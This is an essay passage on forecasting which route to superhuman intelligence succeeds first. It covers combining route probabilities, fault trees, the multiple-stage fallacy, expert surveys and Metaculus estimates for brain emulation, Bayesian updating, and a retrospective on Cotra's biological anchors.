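If smooth trends consist of breakthroughs, it may seem arbitrary to say that one route has a trend and another needs a breakthrough. The distinction also depends on the choice of measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that fits the warships better. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* complains that people pick the measure and the time window to fit the story they want to tell.

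A better measure can even make a jump predictable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must reach thousands of miles an hour early on to cross an ocean. Grace points out that someone who tracked rocket speeds in the 1950s, rather than only bomber speeds, could have predicted a sudden jump in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic.

The objection is right that the difference between a trend that can be extrapolated and a problem that needs a breakthrough is one of degree, but the degree matters. A chip engineer in 1985 couldn't be sure which inventions would keep chips improving for the next twenty years, but similar inventions had already ended several slowdowns. Nobody has yet measured the slow rules of synaptic change in a living brain, so there is no such record to extrapolate from. Continual learning in AI is somewhere in between, because developers can measure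 how much a model's notes help it, but it isn't clear that better notes would ever be enough for continual learning.

A lack of progress should also change a trend forecast more than a breakthrough forecast. If the price of mapping a neuron did not fall for ten years, we should doubt the trend, although a pause of three or four years would be normal by the standards of computer chips. Under Davidson's rule with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, ten more years of failure after 2020 would lower the yearly chance only from 1/365 to 1/375.

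## Why several routes together are likelier than any one

A missing breakthrough could hold up any single route for a century. But only one route has to succeed to produce greater-than-human intelligence, so the chance that at least one succeeds can be a good deal higher than the chance that the most promising route does. How much higher depends mostly on whether the same problems would make several routes fail.

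### Who makes the argument

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises Bostrom's book as saying that having several possible routes makes it more likely that we will reach superintelligence somehow. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom named only two things that could keep machines from ever surpassing us: another dangerous technology destroying us first, or some other catastrophe on that scale. The argument supports eventual success much more than success by any particular date, because a route that takes until 2150 adds nothing to the chance of success by 2050.

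The economist James Miller argued in *Singularity Rising* (2012) that progress on any route helps the others. Genetically enhanced programmers, for example, would probably be better at AI research.

In *Technology Forecasting*, Gwern applies the argument to technology in general. A technology fails only if every way of making it work fails. A critic of the Wright brothers could have correctly shown that their machine would never fly like a bird, and still been wrong to conclude that people would never fly. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, tried several ways of refining uranium and plutonium at once, and although each faced formidable obstacles, only one had to work.

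But the historical projects Gwern describes all succeeded, and he says money was no object for the Manhattan Project. Brain emulation has nothing like that funding, and a neglected route adds little to the combined probability until someone funds it.

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a 2008 post from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky discusses why such arguments persuade people less than they should. A list of possibilities makes its author sound unsure. He quotes the observation that prosecutors rarely tell a jury that the defendant killed for money, or out of jealousy, or in revenge for a blocked promotion, even when they have solid evidence for all three motives.

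Yudkowsky's own list gives reasons to expect AI to improve very fast, rather than ways to build it. Computers might do the research that makes computers faster. Humans are far more capable than chimpanzees despite similar brains, so small changes in design may matter a lot. An AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware. He thought any one of these could be enough to cause very fast improvement. A commenter objected that he kept arguing that a sudden takeoff was possible and then treating it as inevitable. Adding routes to a list can lead to the same mistake, which is easier to avoid if each route is given a probability.

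### Combining the chances

Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the chances that each of n routes succeeds by some date. If the routes are independent, so that learning what happened to one tells us nothing about the others, we can multiply their chances of failure:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If they are not independent, the answer still lies between two limits:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one succeeds) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

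The chance that at least one route succeeds can't be lower than the chance of the most likely route, because that route's success is enough. It also can't be higher than the sum of the routes' individual chances, because that sum covers every possible success and counts a future more than once if several routes succeed in it.

Suppose, for illustration, that five routes have chances of success of 30%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 2%. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 56%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 44%. If they are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 30% to 52%.

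If we raise the first route's chance to 95%, the chance that at least one of the independent routes succeeds is only 96%. The argument therefore matters most when no route is far ahead. It mattered more in 1993 or 2014 than it does in 2026, when many forecasters expect machine learning to succeed decades before anything else. It still matters to someone who thinks machine learning will stall. If the first route in the example fails, the chance that at least one of the other four succeeds is 20%, twice that of the likeliest one alone.

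### When routes fail together

A world war, a permanent ban on the research or a mistake about intelligence itself could stop every route. Vinge (1993) noted in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his symposium paper, that the first three of his four routes (AI, computer networks and brain-computer interfaces) depend on better computer hardware. If single neurons do far more computing than most people thought, as a minority at the 1992 workshop believed, those three would be further away, but the fourth, improving human biology, would not.

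The next table keeps the five routes' chances of success at 30%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 2% and changes only how the routes are connected. If the shared obstacle occurs, all five fail. Otherwise, they succeed or fail independently.

| Connection between the routes | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| No two ever succeed together | 52% |
| Independent | 44% |
| Shared obstacle, 20% likely | 43% |
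| Shared obstacle, 50% likely | 38% |
| Shared obstacle, 70% likely | 30% |

A moderately likely obstacle makes little difference here because the individual chances already allow for it. Forgetting to allow for it would matter more. If a forecaster estimated all five chances assuming peace, a 20% risk of a war that stops every route would cut the total by a fifth, from 44% to 35%.

The exact rule for routes that depend on each other is

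P(all fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given that 1 fails) × P(3 fails, given that 1 and 2 fail) × …

If machine learning failed, the chance of emulation succeeding would depend on why. If governments banned large AI models, emulation might get more time and money. If computers can't do something essential that brains do, emulation would probably fail too.

#### When success in one stops work on another

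Success on one route can also make success on the others less likely, because it removes the reason to pursue them. Suppose that machine learning has a 30% chance of succeeding, and that emulation would have a 10% chance but everyone abandons it if machine learning succeeds. Emulation then succeeds in 10% of the remaining 70% of futures, or 7% overall. The two never both succeed, so the chance that at least one does is 30% plus 7%, or 37%.

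The formula for independent routes gives the same 37% if we use emulation's original 10%. If we use the 7% instead, we get 35%, because we have allowed for the competition twice. Before combining the numbers, a forecaster has to decide whether each one is the chance that a route would succeed if nothing overtook it or the chance that it will actually succeed.

#### When one route helps another

Miller's point is that routes can help each other, but such help raises the probability that at least one route succeeds only if it comes before the first success. AGI might make emulation possible within a year or so, but by then one route has already succeeded. Earlier help counts, as when AI programmers get ideas about the brain from emulation research. If emulation research would contribute mainly in this way, its contribution belongs in the probability for AI, and counting it again as a separate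 route would make the total too high.

### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to work out which combinations of failures could cause an accident, for example at a nuclear power plant. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for a global catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI. The catastrophe is at the top, and each level below it breaks an event into its possible causes. Causes are joined by an "or" gate if any one of them is enough to produce the event above, and by an "and" gate if all of them have to occur.

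One part of the tree covers the creation of a "seed" AI, which could improve itself until it became superintelligent. It needs any one of these:

- AI of a new design, which could be
  - general AI at about human level, perhaps arising from a network of AIs,
  - AI that is weak at most things but has a talent for AI research,
  - neuromorphic AI, or
  - some other new design;
- whole brain emulation, which needs scanning, translation and simulation all to succeed;
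- some other kind of seed AI.

Brain-computer interfaces are not on this list. Barrett and Baum considered them a possible way for people to keep up with AI, but noted that enhanced people could also build unsafe AI.

They put no probabilities in the tree because they thought estimating them rigorously would take much more research. But the calculation is simple once someone supplies the numbers. Suppose scanning has a 60% chance of working, translation a 40% chance if scanning works, and simulation an 80% chance if both do. The "and" gate multiplies these, which gives emulation a 19% chance. If a new design has an independent chance of 30%, the "or" gate puts the chance that at least one route works at 1 − 0.7 × 0.81, about 43%.

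Higher up, an "and" gate combines the creation of a seed AI with another condition, that self-improvement can lead to superintelligence at all. If we give this condition a 70% chance, the 43% falls to 30%. All the routes share this condition, so we place it once, above them, to avoid treating it as a separate risk for each.

Barrett and Baum also considered review boards that could stop risky research, and drew a separate link from the boards to each kind of project. Regulation is therefore an obstacle that the projects share, but it affects some more than others. A board might easily stop a large neuromorphic project but have little effect on AI that emerged from the Internet.

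When they didn't know whether two safety measures were both necessary or either was enough, they drew a gate marked "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. The same method would suit open questions about emulation. For example, researchers might learn the rules of synaptic change from neurons in dishes (say, 50% likely to yield what they need) or from dead tissue (40%). If the two are independent, the chance of success is 20% if researchers need both and 70% if either is enough. Giving those two cases equal weight yields 45%. In this example, uncertainty about whether both are needed matters more than a modest error in either estimate.

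### The case that the routes are really chains

*Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, an online essay from 2011, argues that lists of alternatives make predictions sound safer than they are by hiding what the alternatives have in common. Mary might buy something at the supermarket because she is hungry or thirsty, or because she needs a coffee machine, but in each case she must be a person, she must have money, and the shop must be open. In the same way, the essay says, the many ways in which AGI might prove dangerous all assume that AGI is possible and that it would improve itself explosively.

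One commenter replied that the title's question is a false choice. Any claim made up of "and", "or" and "not" can take the form of "ors" of "ands", or of "ands" of "ors". For example, let A mean that computers can support human-level thought, M that machine-learning methods are good enough, and E that the steps of emulation work. Then

(A and M) or (A and E) = A and (M or E).

The two sides are the same claim, written on the left as two routes and on the right as one bottleneck. Its probability is P(A) × P(M or E, given A), so it can't exceed P(A), however many computer-based routes we add.

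The essay is therefore right that the form of a claim isn't evidence for it, but this applies equally to a claim presented as a long chain of conditions. Holden Karnofsky, whom the essay quotes, thought the case for one AI-safety organisation required many questionable things to be true at once, but he also said that one can rephrase any prediction to sound like a product of indefinitely many conditions. Writers on AI risk also choose different forms. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, Joseph Carlsmith models the risk from power-seeking AI as a chain of conditions, while Nate Soares presents AI risk as having many possible causes.

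So the disagreement is about how likely the shared conditions are. Gwern accepts that a law of physics could block every route to a goal. He also accepts that a technology may have a bottleneck that only one method can get past, and he thought this was true of iterated embryo selection but not of genome synthesis. No law of physics rules out human-level intelligence, because brains have it. Computers might still be unable to have it, but general doubts about what computers can do are harder to defend after the FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026. More specific doubts, about judgement or continual learning, mostly apply only to machine learning, so they don't make the other routes less likely to work.

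In some forecasts, having many routes makes only the first step more likely. *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* presents Vinge's forecast as a sequence: people build computers with at least human intelligence, these quickly make themselves far more intelligent, and the world becomes unrecognisable. If having several routes raised the chance of the first step to 90%, but each later step had only a 50% chance of following, the whole forecast would have about a 23% chance of coming true.

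### The multiple-stage fallacy

Long chains of stages can also mislead people. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at most an even chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

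Yudkowsky called this pattern of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy and blamed three errors. People judge the later stages by today's conditions, when they should assume the earlier stages have succeeded. They overlook other ways of reaching a stage. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so anyone can lower the final estimate by listing more stages.

Treating the steps of brain emulation as independent can make it seem too unlikely. Someone who gives scanning, translation and simulation a 50% chance each gets 12.5% overall. But if researchers had already scanned a whole human brain and turned the images into a working description of every cell, they would know much more neuroscience than we do, and investors would have spent billions on the project. Simulation might then be 90% likely. If translation were 70% likely after a successful scan, the chance of completing all three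 steps would be 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 32%.

The blogger jefftk defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called jefftk's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) an egregious example of the fallacy. In response, jefftk said that each of his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier steps. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance how high the answer would have to be for him to sign up.

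He saw no serious alternative to scanning the frozen brain and emulating it, and gave reviving the body less than a 0.1% chance. Gwern also uses cryonics as an example but thinks such chains leave out too many alternatives. If a cryonics company goes bankrupt, for instance, someone else could keep its patients frozen. The two writers disagree about what could happen to a frozen brain, and no rule for multiplying probabilities can resolve that. Multiplying is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

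The blogger conceded that it is hard to imagine a world in which three surprising things have already happened, and he considered that a reason to take such predictions less seriously. In the first version of his estimate, he also listed so many kinds of "other" failure that they added up to 75%. But he pointed out that businesses routinely use the same method to predict how many people will go through each step towards a purchase, and do much better than by guessing the overall rate. That is good evidence for the method where people have data on every step, but nobody has such data for a first human emulation.

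#### The same error in reverse

Lists of alternatives can be abused in the opposite way. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating each item on a long list makes the total far too high. Suppose ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, for a total of about 10%. A forecaster who can't easily tell 1% from 4% and assigns 4% to each will get about 34%. The post adds that people usually just call the case disjunctive without calculating the total, so nobody sees the overestimate.

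Someone unfamiliar with the field could easily give a weaker route, such as brain-computer interfaces, a 5% chance simply because 0.1% feels too confident. Twenty speculative routes rated this way would together make advanced AI look likely, even if none of them had any evidence behind it.

### What experiments show about lists

Psychologists have found both kinds of error. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between two bets at a time on drawing marbles from bags. In one bet, they drew once from a bag that was half red and half white, and won if the marble was red. In another, they drew seven times from a bag that was only 10% red, putting each marble back before the next draw, and won if at least one was red. Most people preferred the single draw, although it had a 50% chance of winning and the seven draws had a chance of 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

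Most participants in the marble experiment also preferred betting on seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on the single draw, although the chance of winning was only 48%. They apparently started from the chance on one draw, 10% or 90%, and adjusted it too little. *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* quotes a draft by Luke Muehlhauser, which cites later work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman to argue that people underrate an intelligence explosion for the same reason. The experiment gives this argument only limited support, because its participants knew the chance of every draw and knew that the draws were independent. Forecasters of advanced AI don't know the chance that each route will succeed or whether the routes are independent.

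Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) tested what happens when a list is incomplete. They gave some people a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, plus "all other problems", and asked them to estimate how often each was the cause. Others saw a tree with some of the main branches missing. They should have moved those causes into "all other problems", raising it from about 8% to 47%, but they raised it to only 14%. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions.

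In the same experiments, splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler developed this kind of result into a general account of judgement, proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. As Brenner and Koehler explain, the theory separates explicit disjunctions, which list their parts, from implicit ones, which don't. Listing the parts usually makes the whole seem more likely. In one study, participants put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three averages added to 73%.

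By this account, a forecaster who breaks "biological enhancement" down into embryo selection, iterated selection, editing, synthesis and cloning will tend to judge it more likely, despite having learned nothing new. Similarly, listing ways everything could fail, such as war, regulation and a shortage of chips, tends to make success seem less likely.

Listing the parts of a category doesn't always raise people's estimates of its total probability. Wisniewski and co-authors found that naming untypical examples of a category lowered those estimates. Mentioning brain organoids might lower estimates for "biological enhancement" by making the whole category sound far-fetched. Idson, Krantz and colleagues also found errors in both directions in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Support theory doesn't predict such errors for two hypotheses that together cover every possibility.

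The laboratory results therefore suggest a way to check a forecast, but they don't give a fixed correction to apply to it. A forecaster can directly estimate the probability that at least one route will succeed by 2060, then calculate it from separate estimates for each route, and then list how all of them could fail in as much detail as how one could succeed. If the calculated probability is much higher than the direct estimate, the forecaster either ignored real alternatives when making the direct estimate, as Bar-Hillel's participants did, or gave too much credit to routes that only sounded possible once someone had named them.

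## Assigning credence across the routes

A forecaster can use separate estimates for each route to calculate how likely it is that at least one will succeed, but not which will come first. Only one route can be first, so raising one route's probability of being first means lowering another's, or lowering the probability that none ever succeeds.

### Equal shares

A forecaster with no idea which route will win might give each of Bostrom's five routes 20%. If the forecaster then splits machine learning into larger language models, agents that learn by practice, and systems with world models, there are seven routes, and each gets 14%. This lowers emulation from 20% to 14% and raises machine learning as a whole from 20% to 43%, without any new evidence about either.

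Grouping the routes first doesn't help, because the credences then depend on the grouping. A forecaster could give half to software (machine learning and emulation) and half to people (enhancement, interfaces and organisations), then divide each half equally. Emulation would get 25% and enhancement about 17%, whereas an equal split across all five routes would give each 20%.

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky describes a news interview with a man who planned to play a new Australian lottery. The man put his odds of winning at "Fifty-fifty", because he would either win or not. He had split the probability equally between two outcomes when he should have split it equally among the millions of possible combinations of balls. An equal split works for the combinations because a fair draw makes each one equally likely, but nothing makes the routes to advanced AI equally likely.

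Yudkowsky used the same idea to argue that if an AI improved itself explosively, the process would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. The range in between covers only about four of the sixty powers of ten from the shortest meaningful time to the age of the universe, but it fills half of the next two centuries when measured in ordinary years. Yudkowsky called his version "pretty naive". The answer depends largely on the choice of scale, just as the answer for the routes depends largely on the choice of list.

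### What experts and forecasters have said

Surveys offer a less arbitrary starting point, though the ones that asked about routes are old. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) asked conference participants how closely the first human-level machine intelligence would resemble a human brain. Of the 32 who answered, 8 thought whole brain emulation was most likely, 12 a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 a completely artificial design.

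Sandberg and Bostrom found no statistically significant difference between these answers and an even split. But with so few respondents, a real preference would have been hard to detect. Even if only five had chosen emulation and the rest had divided 13 to 14, a standard test would not have ruled out an even split. The respondents had also chosen to attend the conference, and some came in groups that probably shared views.

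*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) gives the full results of a 2012–2013 survey on which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 48% of the 170 respondents. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%, although the leading AI systems of 2026 depend on all three. Emulation got 29%.

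Respondents chose an average of between four and five approaches. About 18% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", which is hard to reconcile with only 4% saying that the chance of such machines would never reach one half. As *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* points out, the survey covered only AI and emulation, so it can't be used to compare them with enhancement or brain-computer interfaces.

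Forecasting websites have questions that address order more directly. In October 2025, 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) put the chance at 1%. The rules in Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* require the emulated person to be functioning, lasting and sane, and to arrive before any other digital intelligence that matches most core human abilities. If neither exists by 2060, the question resolves as neither yes nor no. The 1% therefore leaves out futures in which both take longer than that, which would give emulation the most time to catch up.

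A year later, 92 forecasters on Metaculus gave mind uploading a 0.5% chance of happening before AGI. The difference between 1% and 0.5% may mean little, since nobody will check the answer for years. Another group gave uploading a 4.5% chance of happening by five years after AGI, so they doubted that even very capable AI would deliver it quickly.

One trader in the prediction market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* gave emulation about a 3% chance of coming before any other kind of AGI, and about a 1% chance of doing so by 2053. The trader argued that for emulation to come first, researchers would have to confirm that every part of the model worked before anyone used the same knowledge to build a brain-inspired AI.

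| Source | When | Who answered | Result for emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | 32 conference participants | 25% of people thought it the most likely form |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 respondents in four groups | 29% of people thought it might contribute most |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | 434 forecasters | 1% chance of being the first digital route |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | 92 forecasters | 0.5% chance of coming before AGI |

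The drop from 25% to 0.5% doesn't directly measure a loss of confidence, because the early figures are shares of people and the later ones are probabilities. If everyone in 2011 had given emulation a 30% chance and something else 35%, nobody would have picked emulation. Opinion has probably still moved a long way. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* exaggerates when it calls the view that emulation will arrive too late "the belief of everyone who's thought about this".

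### A race between the routes

One way to go beyond opinion is to estimate how fast each route is moving. Suppose, for illustration, that in every year before anyone succeeds, machine learning has an 8% chance of succeeding, emulation 1% and biological enhancement 0.5%. Leaving ties aside, the chance that route i comes first is its share of the total,

P(i is first) = hᵢ / (h₁ + h₂ + h₃),

where h is a route's yearly chance. Machine learning therefore wins 8/9.5 of the time, or about 84%. Emulation wins about 11% and enhancement about 5%.

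This method avoids the problem with equal shares. If we split machine learning into three approaches with yearly chances of 5%, 2% and 1%, their combined chance of arriving first is still 84%, and emulation's is still 11%.

Assuming a constant chance of success each year overstates the slower routes' odds, because human brain emulation will not succeed next year, and a person born from an embryo selected now will not do research until the late 2040s. If neither route can succeed in the first 15 years, machine learning has a 71% chance of producing advanced AI in that time. Its total chance of coming first rises to 95%, and emulation's falls to 3%.

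Doubt about machine learning has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that current methods lack something essential and that machine learning's yearly chance is only 0.5%. With constant chances for the other routes again, machine learning would then win only a quarter of the time, and emulation half. Combining the two cases gives machine learning 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 25%, or 72%, and gives emulation 18%, more than half of which comes from the case where current methods lack something essential.

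Averaging machine learning's two yearly chances first, to get 6.5%, would overstate its credence at 81% instead of 72%. An average rate doesn't account for the fact that a stall lasts, which gives the other routes decades to catch up.

### Updating on the record since 2014

A forecaster can also start from what seemed reasonable when Bostrom's book appeared and update on what has happened since. Bayes' rule says how:

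P(route i is first, given the record) = P(i) × P(record, given i) / sum of the same product for every route.

P(i) is the prior, the credence in route i before seeing the record. P(record, given i) is the likelihood, the probability of the record if route i will be first. The record is that language models learned to complete programming tasks that take people hours, while the best brain models reproduced parts of a fly's feeding and grooming, and embryo selection offered a gain of a few IQ points.

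All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Which route will be first? | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 50% | 0.20 | 0.100 | 88% |
| Emulation | 25% | 0.02 | 0.005 | 4% |
| Biological enhancement | 15% | 0.02 | 0.003 | 3% |
| Something unlisted | 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 4% |

Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so doubling all four would change nothing. The record is ten times as likely if machine learning comes first as if emulation does, so machine learning goes from twice as likely as emulation to twenty times as likely.

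The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Machine learning | Emulation | Enhancement | Unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Every prior is 25% | 69% | 7% | 7% | 17% |
| Priors of 10% for machine learning and 65% for emulation | 49% | 32% | 7% | 12% |
| Likelihood of 0.04 for machine learning | 61% | 15% | 9% | 15% |
| Likelihood of 0.20 for something unlisted | 78% | 4% | 2% | 16% |

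Anyone who accepts these likelihoods should now favour machine learning, even if they thought in 2014 that emulation was more than six times as likely to come first. A critic such as LeCun would dispute the likelihoods. Large language models could have become very good at programming even if they are a dead end, so the record is weaker evidence than the 0.20 implies.

Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence several times. Models that do well on one of ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath and METR's time horizons tend to do well on the others, so after the first result the second and third add much less. If a forecaster treats the three results as independent, and each as ten times as likely if machine learning will be first than if emulation will be, the odds in favor of machine learning rise by a factor of 1,000, from 2 to 1 to 2,000 to 1. That overstates the evidence.

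The same method shows how much a stall in machine learning should change our minds. Suppose machine learning makes no progress over the next ten years, and that such a stall is ten times as likely if another route will be first as it is if machine learning will be. The probability that machine learning will be first would fall from 88% to 43%, while emulation and the unlisted routes would each rise to 22%. Machine learning would still be the most likely route, but no longer more likely than all its rivals combined.

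### When the model itself may be wrong

All these results assume that the method behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. They argued that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument behind it is correct. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound,

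P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a model gives emulation a 1% chance of coming first, we are 90% confident in the model, and we would put the chance at 10% if the model is wrong. Our overall credence is then 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1, or 1.9%. More than half of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

The effect is much larger for tiny probabilities. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

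To judge how reliable an argument is, Ord and colleagues divide it into theory, model and calculation. The chance that all three are good enough is

P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculation).

Sandberg's simulation of emulation dates, for example, rests on the theory that biological details stop mattering below some scale. Its model is that emulation needs only hardware, scanning and neuroscience, and its calculation is the program that draws the random futures. If we are 97% confident in the theory, 95% in the model and 98% in the calculation, our confidence in the whole is about 90%.

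Calculation errors are surprisingly common. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric. But as the 2026 memo on emulation shows, a wrong number doesn't always make the whole argument unsound.

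A model can also be accurate enough for one question but not for another. Ord and colleagues ask whether a model is "adequate", meaning accurate enough for its purpose, rather than strictly correct. If one route seems likely to succeed around 2035 and another around 2075, a model that is often wrong by ten years can't date either well, but it may still get the order right.

One objection is that model error could lower a probability as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Similarly, almost any alternative to an estimate close to 100% is lower. If we are 80% confident in the Bayesian example and would otherwise give machine learning a 50% chance, machine learning's probability falls from 88% to about 80% (0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 50%).

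The hardest number to justify is the probability to use if the model is wrong. In the emulation example, reducing it from 10% to 2% lowers the total from 1.9% to 1.1%. This number has to come from outside the model, such as from a survey or a different kind of forecast. A second argument reduces the uncertainty only if it is independent of the first, and AI forecasts often aren't independent. Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, but that all three methods have significant limitations.

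### Weighting rival models: Cotra's biological anchors

When several models disagree, a forecaster can give each a weight and average their results. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report is the best-known example in AI forecasting. It covers only one route, training a single very large model, but it shows the uses and limits of this kind of averaging.

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much. Nobody knew how much it would take, so she used six estimates based on biology. Three of them start from the brain's processing power and differ in how much data they assume is needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped.

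| Anchor | What it takes as a guide | Central estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | the computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, three versions | a network with the brain's processing power | 10³² to 10³⁷ | 65% in total |
| Genome | a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
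| None of these | all the anchors are much too low | – | 10% |

The chance that a transformative model is affordable by a given year is the weighted sum of the chances under each anchor. Suppose, for some year, that the chance is 90% under the lifetime anchor, 50% under the neural network anchors, 60% under the genome anchor and 5% under the evolution anchor. If the last 10% contributes nothing, the total is

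0.05 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 43.5%.

Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She chose 2050 as her median. She thought the model was too optimistic about the near future, because of unforeseen bottlenecks, and too pessimistic about the distant future, because researchers would probably find other ways to build it.

#### What went wrong

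*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, argues that the forecast's main error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, and the later estimate was about 200%. The choice of anchors mattered less, since keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the forecast. Cotra also came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper.

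Altogether, her model implied that effective computing power (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It actually grew by a factor of about 10.7. A 10¹²-fold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. By comparison, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by less than two years, even at the slower rate.

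Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a single paper about image recognition, and said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn objected that the model used a single value for each such rate instead of a range. Averaging over six anchors reduced the effect of an error in any one of them, but an error in an assumption they all shared would still affect the whole forecast.

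Other critics also had a mixed record. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast depended on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that he was right that one or two inputs mattered far more than the rest, but wrong about which. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach had appeared by early 2026, but he had also argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better first. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, the real disagreement is over whether an estimate like Cotra's can work when the forecaster is so uncertain about the world.

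Measurements made since Cotra's forecast show that her growth rates were wrong. With the later rates, an updated version of the model Davidson published in 2023 gives AGI in 2030 instead of 2043. That result is still a forecast, so it can't prove that Cotra's dates were wrong.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra raised her credence in transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. She had seen faster progress than she expected, and thought developers might be able to train such systems on tasks with quick feedback. But she had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, so part of the change comes from the new definition rather than new evidence.

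Later models use measurements of AI instead of biology. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original AI Futures model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to take over programming at a leading company. This is an improvement because researchers can measure time horizons every few months but can't rerun evolution. The model still forecasts only one route, though. Giving it more weight than Cotra's changes when we should expect machine learning to produce advanced AI, and affects the other routes only by changing how much time they have to get there first.

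### How much to reserve for unlisted routes

The 10% for "something unlisted" in the Bayesian example is the credence in a catch-all hypothesis, that the truth is not on the list. Leaving it out would give unlisted routes a credence of zero, which no evidence could raise under Bayes' rule.

How much credence the catch-all should get depends on how specific the listed routes are. If one item is "artificial intelligence", it covers almost any program anyone might write and leaves little for the catch-all. If the item is "today's language models with more computing power", the catch-all has to cover every new kind of AI as well as any route outside AI. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, 32.5% of respondents thought that "currently completely unknown" methods might be among the main contributors. Whether they were right depends on how specifically methods are defined. The transformer didn't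 exist yet, but neural networks did, and the survey listed those as a separate option.

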